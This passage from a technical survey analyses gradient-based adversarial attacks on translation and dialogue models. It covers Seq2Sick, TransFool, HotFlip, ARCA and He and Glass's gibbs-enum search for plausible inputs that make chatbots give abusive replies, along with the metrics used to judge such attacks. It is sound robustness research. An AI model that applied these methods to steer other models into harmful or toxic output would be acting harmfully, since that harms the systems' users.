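| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |

The texts to be summarised averaged 30 to 36 words, so changing two words leaves most of the text alone. The captions averaged only 11.5 words, and a three-keyword attack that changes 5.3 of them rewrites almost half the caption.

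The changes also made the text less natural. On DUC2003, average perplexity rose from 102 for the originals to 160 with one keyword and 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their inputs keep the original syntactic structure, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity more than three times as high. To check whether the meaning was preserved, they ran a sentiment classifier on 500 DUC2003 sentences, and only 2.2% changed class. This is weak evidence, because sentences with very different meanings can have the same sentiment.

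With "police arrest" as the keywords, Cheng and colleagues' attack changed "congolese rebels" to "nordic detectives" in one news report and put "detectives" and "apprehended" into another, about food shortages in North Korea. A summary that mentions police is reasonable for a text that mentions detectives. Cheng and colleagues instead see a sign that the model attends to the wrong words, because the changed words tend to occur together with the keywords in the training data. When Wu and colleagues ran the one-keyword attack on an English-Chinese Transformer, it succeeded on 59.17% of sentences, but 44.22% of those successes were invalid.

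### Measuring similarity with a language model

Seq2Sick measures distance in the embedding space of the model under attack, where nearby words do not reliably have similar meanings. In their 2023 keyword attack, Sadrizadeh and colleagues instead measured similarity in the embedding space of the language model GPT-2. Because the gradient must pass through the translator, the attack needs a mapping between the two spaces. They trained GPT-2 jointly with a linear function that converts translator embeddings into GPT-2 embeddings, using next-token prediction.

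The attack minimises

$$-\log p_k(t \mid x') + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \cos(v_i, v'_i)\big)$$

where $t$ is the keyword, $p_k$ is its probability at output position $k$, and $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the language-model embeddings of the $i$-th original and altered tokens. Projection also takes place in the language model's space and selects the token with the highest cosine similarity.

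Position $k$ is where the keyword's deficit is smallest. The attack chooses it again in every round because each change to the input also changes the logits. The minimum in Seq2Sick's loss selects the position implicitly, whereas a loss based on the probability at one position requires choosing it explicitly. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fixed the position at the start, the success rate dropped sharply.

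The 2023 attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues keeps a list of the sentences it has already produced and adopts the projected vectors only if they form a new sentence. Otherwise it continues from the unprojected point. They introduced this rule to prevent loops, but it also allows small steps to add up. Suppose "helps" lies at 0 on a line and "aids" at 1. A gradient step of 0.3 ends nearest to "helps", so projection cancels it, and an attack that always projects could repeat this step forever. Under the rule, the attack continues from 0.3, and a second step reaches 0.6, where "aids" is nearest.

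They compared the two attacks on Marian, a set of open Transformer translators, using 1,000 news sentences for each language pair. The keyword was the word for "war".

| | Success, French | Success, German | Similarity, French | Similarity, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 attack | 99.29% | 83.84% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Seq2Sick | 86.68% | 27.41% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The similarity scores compare the original and altered English sentences, for successful attacks only. Some of the new attack's lead may come from its repeated attempts at lower penalty weights, since the paper describes no such retries for Seq2Sick. The paper also doesn't explain why Seq2Sick did so much worse in German than in French. The new attack was also faster, taking 8.2 seconds per French sentence against 38.4 for Seq2Sick.

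"War" is an arbitrary target that may be far from anything the translator would output. In a second test, the keyword was the translator's $n$-th most likely token at the easiest position. In French, success rose from 76.13% for the second most likely token to 85.50% for the hundredth, although one would expect the second to be the easiest to insert. Similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.84, so heavier editing may explain the higher success. Seq2Sick reached 69.26% and 61.87% on the same targets, with almost the same similarity scores as the newer attack, so the newer attack's advantage in similarity is clear only for harder targets such as "war".

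### TransFool and the fluency term

Comparing words one at a time says little about whether they form a sentence. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, added a term for fluency to an untargeted attack:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{Sim}} + \beta L_{\text{LM}}$$

$L_{\text{Adv}}$ is the average log-probability of the reference translation's tokens under the translator, each given the correct tokens before it. Minimising it makes the correct translation improbable. $L_{\text{Sim}}$ is the same average cosine distance as in the keyword attack. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the altered sentence under the language model, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The weights were $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 1.8$. All three terms are goals or soft constraints, so the only hard constraint is the requirement to use real tokens. The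 terms also conflict, since raising $\beta$ made the altered sentences less similar to the originals.

The search stops when the translation's BLEU score against the reference falls to 40% of its original value. An attack counts as a success if the score falls by more than half. Against Marian, TransFool succeeded on 69.38% of sentences from English into French, 69.49% into German and 73.82% into Chinese. A version of Seq2Sick adapted to the same goal reached 27.01%, 35.60% and 28.76%. Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack, kNN, reached between 31% and 39%.

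When TransFool was switched back to the translator's embeddings and retuned to about the same success rate, similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and perplexity rose from 177 to 193. This is better evidence for the language model's embeddings than the comparison with Seq2Sick, because it changes one component at a time. The language model's embeddings improve the quality of the text rather than the number of successes.

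Average perplexity over all attacked sentences can be a misleading measure of fluency because it includes failed attacks. In French, the averages were similar, at 175 for Seq2Sick and 182 for TransFool, but Seq2Sick failed on most sentences. Among successful attacks alone, perplexity was 649 for Seq2Sick and 230 for TransFool.

TransFool also works without access to the target model's parameters. The attacker computes gradients on Marian, sends the altered sentences to the target and stops when the target's translation is bad enough. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested this on mBART50, a translation model for 50 languages.

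| Target | Gradients from | French | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | Marian | 69.38% | 69.49% | 73.82% |
| mBART50 | mBART50 | 60.68% | 62.87% | 57.50% |
| mBART50 | Marian | 70.19% | 66.76% | 63.27% |

The attack therefore worked better on mBART50 with another model's gradients than with mBART50's own. It needed between 23 and 36 queries per sentence on average, compared with more than 1,200 for WSLS, a word-replacement attack that uses no gradients. At the time of the study, it succeeded on 67.83% of sentences that Google Translate translated into French. Gradients from the English-French Marian model also led to a 67.42% success rate against Google's English-German system, so the two models did not need to share a target language.

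Sadrizadeh and colleagues infer from this that TransFool finds weaknesses common to different translators. Another possible explanation is that the attack changes what the English sentence means. Any competent translator, into any language, would then depart from the original reference translation.

### Near vectors, different meanings

One of TransFool's examples is a news sentence about American states testing a road charge, of which "the most eager is Oregon". The attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French translation then left out "the most eager", which is a real error. But the substitution also made the English sentence false, and it would have lowered the BLEU score even without that error.

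In another example, the attack replaced four words in a sentence about plans to overhaul an outdated road-funding system. "Devices" became "vehicles", "controversial" became "unjustified", "state" became "city", and "outdated" became "clearer". The last change removes the reason for the overhaul. The German translator rendered all four new words correctly.

Replacing four words can almost meet the success criterion even if the model translates every replacement correctly. Suppose a 27-word translation matches its reference exactly, and then four well-separated words change. BLEU falls from 100 to about 57, because each new word can break as many as four of the matching four-word sequences. With five changed words, BLEU falls to about 43 and the attack counts as a success, although the translator has made no mistake. TransFool's successful attacks on the English-French model changed about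 15% of the tokens, which is four in a sentence of 27.

This doesn't account for all the successes. Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French output back into English and compared it with the input using BLEURT-20, a learned measure of similarity. The original sentences scored 0.81 and the altered ones 0.73. Translation therefore lost more of the altered sentences' content, although the back-translation model may also handle unusual text poorly. In a separate survey, people compared the altered English with both the translator's French output and the reference translation of the original sentence. They rated the reference higher even though it was written for a different sentence, which is good evidence of real damage.

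People also rated 90 of the altered English sentences on scales from 0 to 100. TransFool averaged 67.8 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency, better than both other attacks. Under the raters' guidelines, a similarity score of 67.8 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details. If the detail is a name, a number or a date, changing it can change the main point of the sentence.

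Better embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it. A language model learns from the contexts in which words occur, and "Oregon" and "Quebec" occur in similar contexts, as do "helps" and "arrests" after "policeman". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words close together in embedding space need not have similar meanings. The fluency term doesn't prevent such swaps either.

A later version of the projection step has the same limitation. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) look up the 20 tokens nearest to the optimised vector and keep the one that gives the most fluent text according to GPT-2. Their formal problem limits the language model's loss, but the published algorithm never checks this limit, so the attack uses the best of the 20 candidates even if none of them is fluent.

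### Tests on newer translators

The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, apart from Google's. *Vision-fused Attack* (Xue, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used Seq2Sick and the 2023 keyword attack to create Chinese inputs against a Marian model, then had four large language models (LLaMA-13B, BaiChuan-13B, GPT-3.5 and Baidu's ERNIE) translate them into English. On news text, BLEU fell by 18% to 26%. Between 17% and 31% of the inputs cut a translation's score by more than half.

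The two attacks had lowered BLEU by 22% and 25% on Marian itself, so the inputs did about as much harm to models they were not designed for. This would happen if the attacks had changed the meaning of the inputs, and human judgments suggest that they did. Xue and colleagues showed 105 people 20 successful inputs from each attack, and on average the readers judged only about four of the 20 to have kept the original meaning.

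In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems. They used gradients to replace tokens one at a time, without projection, and did not try to preserve the original meaning. They avoided the problem of outdated references by scoring each translation against its own altered source with xCOMET, an automatic measure from 0 to 1. Their stronger method lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.82, with drops of 0.13 for NLLB-200, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, so gradient-guided changes to the input can still make current translators do worse. Human ratings of NLLB's translations fell less clearly, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error.

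The same experiment casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of fluency. The method's last stage minimised perplexity directly, and the altered texts averaged 68.5, slightly below the originals' 69.3. Yet human raters gave the altered texts 2.4 out of 5 for grammar and the originals 4.0.

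## Searching one token at a time

Projection fails when the optimised vector lies too far from any real word. An attack can avoid this problem by replacing one token at a time, so that every step produces a real sentence. The attacker uses the gradient to rank the possible replacements, and can first remove any that break a hard constraint.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current word at position $i$, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g_i$ the gradient of the attack loss $L$ with respect to $e_i$. For a small enough move, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

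$$L(e') - L(e_i) \approx (e' - e_i)^\top g_i$$

The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies each coordinate of the change in embedding by the matching coordinate of the gradient and adds the results. The attacker computes it for every word at every position and looks for the lowest value. Michel and colleagues used this rule to attack translation models, but they defined the loss to increase with the damage, so they look for the highest value.

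In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, "helps" is at (1, 1) and the loss is the squared distance from (2, 0.5). The loss at "helps" is then $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, and the gradient is (−2, 1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aids | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.6 | −0.52 |
| assists | (1.8, 0.9) | (0.8, −0.1) | −1.7 | −1.05 |
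| supports | (0.8, 1.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | +0.8 | +1.00 |
| piano | (4, 0) | (3, −1) | −7.0 | +3.00 |

The estimate is good for "aids", which lies close to "helps", but useless for "piano", which lies far beyond the target. For "piano", it predicts a drop of 7 in a loss that starts at 1.25 and cannot go below zero. "Piano" therefore ranks first, but an attacker who runs the top two or three candidates through the real model finds that it raises the loss, and chooses "assists" instead.

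The rule comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which describes an attack on text classifiers. It is fast because one forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every replacement at every position, whereas computing exact losses takes a forward pass for each replacement. Most later methods combine these estimates with exact losses. For example, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the rule to pick candidates, then chooses among them by their exact loss.

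Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on a real translator by changing one letter in every word of their German test sentences and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order, so the estimate is good enough for making a shortlist. The correlation may slightly overstate the estimate's accuracy, because both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence and so tend to be larger for long sentences.

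*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, a later attack on decoder-only language models that tries to improve the shortlist. The straight-line estimate gets worse with distance from the current word, so ARCA averages gradients taken at several random words rather than only at the current one, then tests the best candidates exactly. The task was to make GPT-2 write a given toxic phrase of three tokens. Among phrases that at least one method produced, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, which uses the gradient at the current word.

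Ranking candidate replacements better doesn't help if the constraints leave few candidates. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words in film reviews, requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two replacements, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

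### Removing a word and replacing a word

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models that read French, German or Czech letter by letter and output English words. The attack can replace, insert or delete a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. Inserting or deleting a letter shifts all the later letters in the word, so the attack treats either edit as a series of replacements and adds up their estimated effects. The edited word must not be a real word.

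Let $J(x, y)$ be the negative log-probability that the model assigns to $y$ given the input $x$. An untargeted attack maximises it for the whole correct translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues added two attacks with narrower goals. A "controlled" attack removes the word $y_t$ from the translation, and a "targeted" attack puts another word, $y_{t'}$, in its place:

$$\text{controlled: } \max_{x'} J(x', y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \max_{x'} -J(x', y_{t'})$$

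Suppose the translator gives "hilft" a probability of 0.8 and "verhaftet" 0.001. The controlled attack only has to lower the probability of "hilft" until some other word, no matter which, is more likely. The targeted attack has to make "verhaftet" more likely than every other word in the vocabulary.

Neither loss protects the rest of the translation, so the success test has to. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{adv}$ the one after the attack, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack, which is $T$ with that single word exchanged. For a controlled attack, a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The attack succeeds if

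$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

A higher $\alpha$ requires a cleaner attack. The test as printed is flawed, because an attack that changed nothing would score above 1, since $T$ resembles itself more than $T_p$ resembles $T$. Ebrahimi and colleagues presumably also checked that the attack had removed the word.

With the untargeted goal, using the gradient to choose edits made surprisingly little difference. One gradient-guided edit in every word cut BLEU from above 30 to between 4 and 6 for French and German, and random edits were almost as destructive. For swaps in German, random edits did slightly more damage, lowering BLEU to 4.74, compared with 4.94 for gradient-guided ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that a translator so easily disrupted is a poor test of an attack, and they recommend specific goals instead.

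The gradient mattered much more for removing a chosen word. Successful attacks on the French model needed an average of 1.9 edits with gradient guidance and 7.7 with random selection. The averages were 1.9 and 6.5 for German, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. For French, the guided search queried the model 2,300 times and the random one 8,900 times. These look like totals over the 1,100 or so test sentences, which would be about two and eight queries per sentence. Running times were still comparable because the guided attack also has to compute and sort gradients.

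Replacing a word was far harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search of width 5, ranking partial attacks by their true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit. They mostly tried to make the translator replace the original word with its second choice for that position. When they aimed for its hundredth choice instead, the success rate fell by more than a factor of ten.

The example of a hundredth choice shows how the content constraint can fail. The attack turned the ten-letter German word for "competition" into an unrecognisable jumble of sixteen letters, and the translator wrote "throwaway planet". The jumble is not a real word, so the input obeys the rule. But the sentence no longer contains "competition" in any legible form, so leaving it out is hardly a translation error.

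Translation models have since become much less sensitive to spelling. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped two letters in a growing share of the words and measured quality with COMET, a learned score that was between 88 and 90 for all the German-English systems on clean text. Their fitted trend shows that a swap in every word lowers the score by 66 points for OPUS, a small model for a single language pair, 18 for NLLB-200 and only 4 for GPT-3.5. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because M2M-100, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS in a similar test on English-French. But these swaps were random. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed several times fewer edits when they used the gradient to choose them instead of choosing at random, so good results on random typos are weak evidence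 of robustness to attacks with a specific goal.

### He and Glass's question

The attacks described so far start from an original sentence whose meaning the input should keep. He and Glass used no original sentence. They asked whether a message that a user might plausibly type could make a dialogue model trained on ordinary conversation give a reply such as "shut up" or "i hate you". The only content constraint is then that the input be plausible.

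They trained small recurrent encoder-decoder models on three collections of dialogue. Ubuntu contains technical-support chats and Switchboard contains recorded telephone conversations, and both are mostly friendly. OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue with plenty of abuse. They trained two models on each collection. One passes only the encoder's last state to the decoder, and the other uses attention, which lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's states. The input was the previous message, up to 15 words long.

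The targets came from three lists. The malicious list has 1,000 sentences, which He and Glass made from 200 prototypes by adding words such as "oh" or "well", so many are nearly identical. It mixes threats with mild rebuffs such as "give me a break". The normal list has 500 replies that the model had produced on test data. An input that produces each of these replies must exist, so the list tests the search method. The random list has 500 strings of up to eight common words in no sensible order.

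Their first attempt used continuous optimisation on the Ubuntu model with attention. When the input could be any sequence of vectors, they found one that produced the exact target for 95% of the normal list and 7.2% of the malicious list. They also tried a version meant to stay closer to real words. It describes each input position by a vector $x_t$ with one entry between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. A real word is a "one-hot" vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. To push the vectors towards that shape, He and Glass added the penalty

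$$\sum_t \big( \|x_t\|_1 - 2 \max_j x_{t,j} \big),$$

which is the sum of all the smaller entries minus the largest one. The version reached 63.4% of normal targets and 1.7% of malicious ones. Then they replaced each vector with the one-hot vector of its largest entry, and both rates fell to zero.

The penalty had already brought the vectors close to one-hot. But a recurrent encoder carries a small error at one word into its state for the next, and He and Glass measured how these errors accumulated along the sentence until the decoder produced a completely different output. Cheng and colleagues had failed in the same way when they projected only at the end.

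Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for almost all parameter settings, a GPT-style Transformer can produce any sequence of output vectors from some sequence of input vectors. They used this result to make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a news article published years after the model was trained. The proof assumes direct control over the input vectors, which makes the problem easier, and they state that it does not directly cover prompts made of real tokens. An attack on input vectors can therefore succeed for almost any target output, so its success is poor evidence that any actual sentence would have the same effect.

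### Three criteria for a hit

He and Glass suspected that greedy decoding would rarely produce malicious replies. Dialogue systems often sample their words at random according to the model's probabilities, however, so they also defined hits by probability. For a target reply $y$ of $m$ tokens, including the marker that ends it, the criteria are:

- **Greedy:** the model's greedy output is exactly $y$.
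- **Average:** $\frac{1}{m} \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \ge T_{out}$.
- **Minimum:** $\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \ge T_{out}$ for every $t$.

The threshold $T_{out}$ is the average log-probability per word that the model gives to real replies in the test data. For the Ubuntu model without attention it is −3.95, a probability of about 1.9% per word.

As with the language-model threshold on inputs, an average can be high even if one word is very improbable. The minimum criterion rejects "i hate you" if the model gives "hate" a probability of only 0.03%, even when the average passes.

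Each probability criterion has a weaker version that allows any input and a stronger version that also requires the input to reach the language-model threshold. The greedy criterion has no stronger version because greedy hits on malicious targets were so rare even without the threshold.

### The gibbs-enum algorithm

The search minimises

$$L(x; y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \; - \; \lambda_{in}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

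where $n$ is the length of the input and $\lambda_{in}$ is 1 if the input has to be plausible and 0 otherwise. The search also scales down the term of any target word that already meets its requirement, so that effort goes to the words that do not. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a sentence sampled from the language model if the input has to be plausible, and from random words otherwise.
2. At the first position, use the gradient to pick the 100 most promising replacements.
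3. Compute the true loss for each, and keep the best one if it improves on the current word.
4. Move to the next position and do the same, up to the end of the sentence.
5. Repeat the sweep until one brings no improvement, or 50 sweeps are over.

He and Glass ran this search from ten starting points for each target and kept the best result. With 15 positions, a sweep requires evaluating the loss 1,500 times. Trying all 30,000 words of the Ubuntu vocabulary at every position would require 450,000 evaluations.

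Gibbs-enum is named after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that also updates one variable at a time, but gibbs-enum never accepts a worse sentence. It can therefore stop at a sentence that no single replacement improves, even if changing two words together would. Restarts help only up to a point. For the Ubuntu model without attention, extra restarts and longer shortlists soon stopped raising the hit rate on normal targets, which levelled off at around 60%.

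### What the search found

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model without attention and the second for the model with it.

| Targets and criterion | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65% / 82.8% | 99.4% / 100% | 99.4% / 100% |
| Malicious, greedy, any input | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 6.6% |
| Malicious, minimum, any input | 13.6% / 16.7% | 0% / 0.1% | 29.4% / 29.4% |
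| Malicious, minimum, plausible input | 9.1% / 10.2% | 0% / 0% | 8.8% / 9.8% |
| Malicious, average, plausible input | 48.6% / 49.2% | 18.7% / 19.6% | 59.4% / 60.8% |
| Random, any criterion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The rows for normal targets are not comparable across the collections. He and Glass used the greedy criterion for Ubuntu. Under greedy decoding, the other models gave nearly the same few replies to every input, so for those models He and Glass sampled the normal targets and used the minimum criterion, which is easier to meet.

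On Ubuntu, where projection had failed completely, gibbs-enum found plausible inputs that made about one in ten malicious replies meet the minimum criterion. One input is a question about how to change a password, and its target reply is "what is your password". More than 70% of the malicious replies that met the criterion never occur in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. He and Glass trace "i will kill you" to support chats in which people talk about killing processes, meaning stopping programs. The model has learned that "kill" is a normal word here but not which objects it should take. They attribute this to models being trained on what to say but never on what not to say, and they later developed a training method based on this explanation.

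Almost all attacks on the Switchboard model failed, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer. Giving the model the previous message lowered the perplexity of the reply from about 62 to 52 on Ubuntu, but only from 42 to 40 on Switchboard. The Switchboard model's replies therefore depend little on its input, so an attacker who controls only the input has little influence over them.

The greedy hits on OpenSubtitles all came from strings of unconnected words, which no user would type.

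### What a probability-based hit means for users

He and Glass write that some plausible inputs give malicious replies a higher probability than proper ones. They compare a malicious reply's score with the average score of real replies in the test data, not with the score of the model's most probable reply to the same input. A dialogue model spreads its probability over a very large number of possible replies, so any particular real reply is improbable too.

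The minimum criterion guarantees very little for a whole sentence. For a reply of four words and an end marker, the floor is $e^{-3.95 \times 5}$, or about one in 380 million. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the number of samples $n$ needed to see an output of probability $p_z$ at least once with probability $p$:

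$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - p)}{\log(1 - p_z)}$$

If all five tokens have probabilities at the floor, it takes about 260 million attempts with the same input to have an even chance of seeing the reply. If the model instead gave each token a probability of 20%, about 2,200 attempts would be enough. The hit rates do not distinguish these two cases. The average criterion is weaker still. Many systems sample only from the $k$ most probable words, and a reply can pass on average while containing a word outside that set.

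However, the zero under greedy decoding is less reassuring than it looks. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which greedy decoding from the language model Pythia 12B missed a memorised passage because one of its tokens ranked second. When sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time. A user also doesn't care which offensive reply appears, so the relevant probability is the total across all the variants.

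The plausibility of the input needs the same caution. A 15-word message at the Ubuntu threshold has a probability of about $10^{-27}$ under the language model, so practically nobody will ever type it word for word. But it resembles what users type, and the practical risk depends on how many similar messages have the same effect. He and Glass looked for one input per target, so they did not measure that number.

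One can estimate that risk by sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability $p_i$ that query $i$ produces a given behaviour, and compute the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ queries as $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. Since most of the risk often lies in a few queries with unusually high probabilities, they extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small sample. In 86% of their tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Sampling estimates how often a failure will occur among queries of a given kind, whereas a search like gibbs-enum can find failures that no sample of ordinary size would contain.

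### What a failed search leaves open

Gibbs-enum missed 35% of the normal Ubuntu targets on one model and 17% on the other, even though every target had an input that produces it. It found no greedy hits for the malicious Ubuntu replies, but because it misses targets that can be reached, this is some evidence that such hits are rare, not proof that there are none. The criterion is also narrow, because it excludes insults that aren't on the list and listed insults with an extra word at the end.

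Other search methods have done much worse on problems with known solutions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a test in which brute force first found inputs that make GPT-2 write a rare token. ARCA then solved 11.1% of these cases, and GBDA, the gradient-based attack by Guo and colleagues, solved 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Someone relying on these attacks would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 was robust in the remaining cases.

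The search may also fail because no input produces the target. In the ARCA experiments, Jones and colleagues note that greedy decoding may never produce some outputs, whatever the prompt, and they list proving that a model lacks a failure as an unsolved task. The random strings may be such outputs. He and Glass take the zero hit rate to mean that nobody can steer these models arbitrarily, because the decoder works much like a language model and is unlikely to produce ungrammatical text. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the rate stayed at zero when they halved the required probability per word. But for these strings, unlike the normal targets, nobody knows whether such an input exists.

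Only exhaustive search settles the question, and it is feasible only for toy models. He and Glass trained one to predict the letters of the next word from the letters of the current word, and report trying all $33^6$ possible inputs, about 1.3 billion. The counts in their results imply only about 13 million outputs, perhaps because they removed duplicates. None of 500 malicious strings appeared as a complete output, but for the model without attention, 0.36% of them, or about two, appeared inside a longer output.

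## Measuring whether the input kept its meaning

Unlike He and Glass's attack, most attacks on translation models start from an original sentence, and someone has to check afterwards whether the attack preserved its meaning. In 2019 Michel and colleagues proposed judging untargeted attacks by whether the altered input keeps the meaning of the source sentence and the model's output loses it. They point out that without the first condition, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid adversarial version of "he's very adversarial".

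### A score for both halves

Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the reference translation. The model translates $x$ as $y_M$ and $x'$ as $y'_M$. Source similarity, $s_{src}(x, x')$, runs from 0 to 1. On the output side, the same kind of score compares each translation with the reference, and the relative fall is

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_{tgt}(y, y_M) - s_{tgt}(y, y'_M)}{s_{tgt}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

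If the translation scores 0.60 before the attack and 0.45 after it, the relative fall is 0.25. Michel and colleagues use a relative fall because some language pairs are easier to translate than others. A French-English translator starts from a higher score than a Czech-English one, so it can lose more points.

The attack's success is defined as $S = s_{src} + d_{tgt}$, the sum of the source similarity and the fall in target similarity. When $S$ is above 1, $d_{tgt}$ is larger than $1 - s_{src}$, so the attack has destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. For example, a source similarity of 0.80 and a fall of 0.25 give $S = 1.05$.

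An attack that changes nothing has a source similarity of 1 and a fall of 0, so it scores 1. Any attack that scores lower is worse than leaving the sentence alone. Very different attacks can also have similar sums. A typo that barely affects the translation might score 0.98 + 0.03 and a complete rewrite 0.30 + 0.75, and both would pass. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately and using the sum only when a single number is necessary.

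### How well the automatic scores match human ratings

The criterion doesn't specify how to measure similarity. Michel and colleagues compared BLEU and chrF with METEOR, a word-matching score that also counts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches but needs dictionaries for each language.

They attacked a French-English LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and collected 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences. A third of the pairs came from attacks without constraints, a third from kNN and a third from CharSwap. Equal numbers of pairs had one, two and three replaced words. They also collected 1,200 English pairs, of which 900 matched the reference with the translation of an altered input and 300 matched it with the translation of an unaltered input.

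Two people rated each pair from 0 to 5, and a third decided when they disagreed. A 0 means the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless. A 2 means some key information differs, a 3 means only details differ, and a 4 means the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. A 5 also requires both sentences to be well formed. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with these ratings.

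| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English outputs | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even the best figure is modest. A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

Michel and colleagues also found that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. A score well below 78 is therefore a warning sign, but a score above 78 doesn't guarantee that the meaning was kept, because the 90% figure covers only highly rated pairs and bad pairs may also score above 78.

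### Three attacks compared

With chrF as the measure, they let each attack replace up to three words. These are the results for the word-based French-English LSTM, on a scale where 100 corresponds to a sum of 1:

| Attack | Source chrF | Relative fall in output chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.9 |
| kNN | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.8 |
| CharSwap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.2 |

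The unconstrained attack does the most damage to the output, but the input lost 25.7 points and the output 25.6%. A translator that faithfully rendered every altered sentence might produce roughly this result, since its translations would differ from the old references about as much as the altered inputs differ from the originals. kNN keeps slightly more of the source, but its damage to the output falls by far more. Only CharSwap damages the output more than the input, and so improves on leaving the input unchanged.

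The pattern holds beyond this one model. Michel and colleagues tested LSTMs and Transformers translating from French, German and Czech, with vocabularies of either whole words or subwords. CharSwap's sum is above 100 in all twelve combinations, and kNN's in none. The unconstrained attack's sum exceeds 100 in only one combination, where it is 100.5.

CharSwap succeeds against word-based models partly because its rule produces out-of-vocabulary misspellings, which these models all map to the same "unknown" token. The fall is 19.75 for the subword version of the LSTM, compared with 23.60 for the word-based version, but the sum is still 107.7.

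The score can miss attacks that leave a sentence readable but damage its translation. In one successful attack, three misspelled words in a French sentence about people reinvesting money in lawsuits reduced the translation to "de plus." Source chrF was 80.89 and the output's score fell by 84.06%, which is the kind of case the criterion is meant to find. Michel and colleagues list as unsuccessful another attack, which changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" and the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A reader of French can still make out the month, but the translation omits it. Source chrF was only 54.46 because two typos are a large part of a short sentence, and the measured damage was zero because the reference happened to begin with "This is".

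### Does chrF favour misspellings?

Because chrF compares characters, it may be too lenient towards misspellings. "Hepls" contains all five letters of "helps", while the synonym "aids" shares only the "s". By this count, even "arrests" is closer to "helps" than "aids" is, because it shares two letters. CharSwap's high source scores could therefore result from chrF's leniency rather than from preserved meaning.

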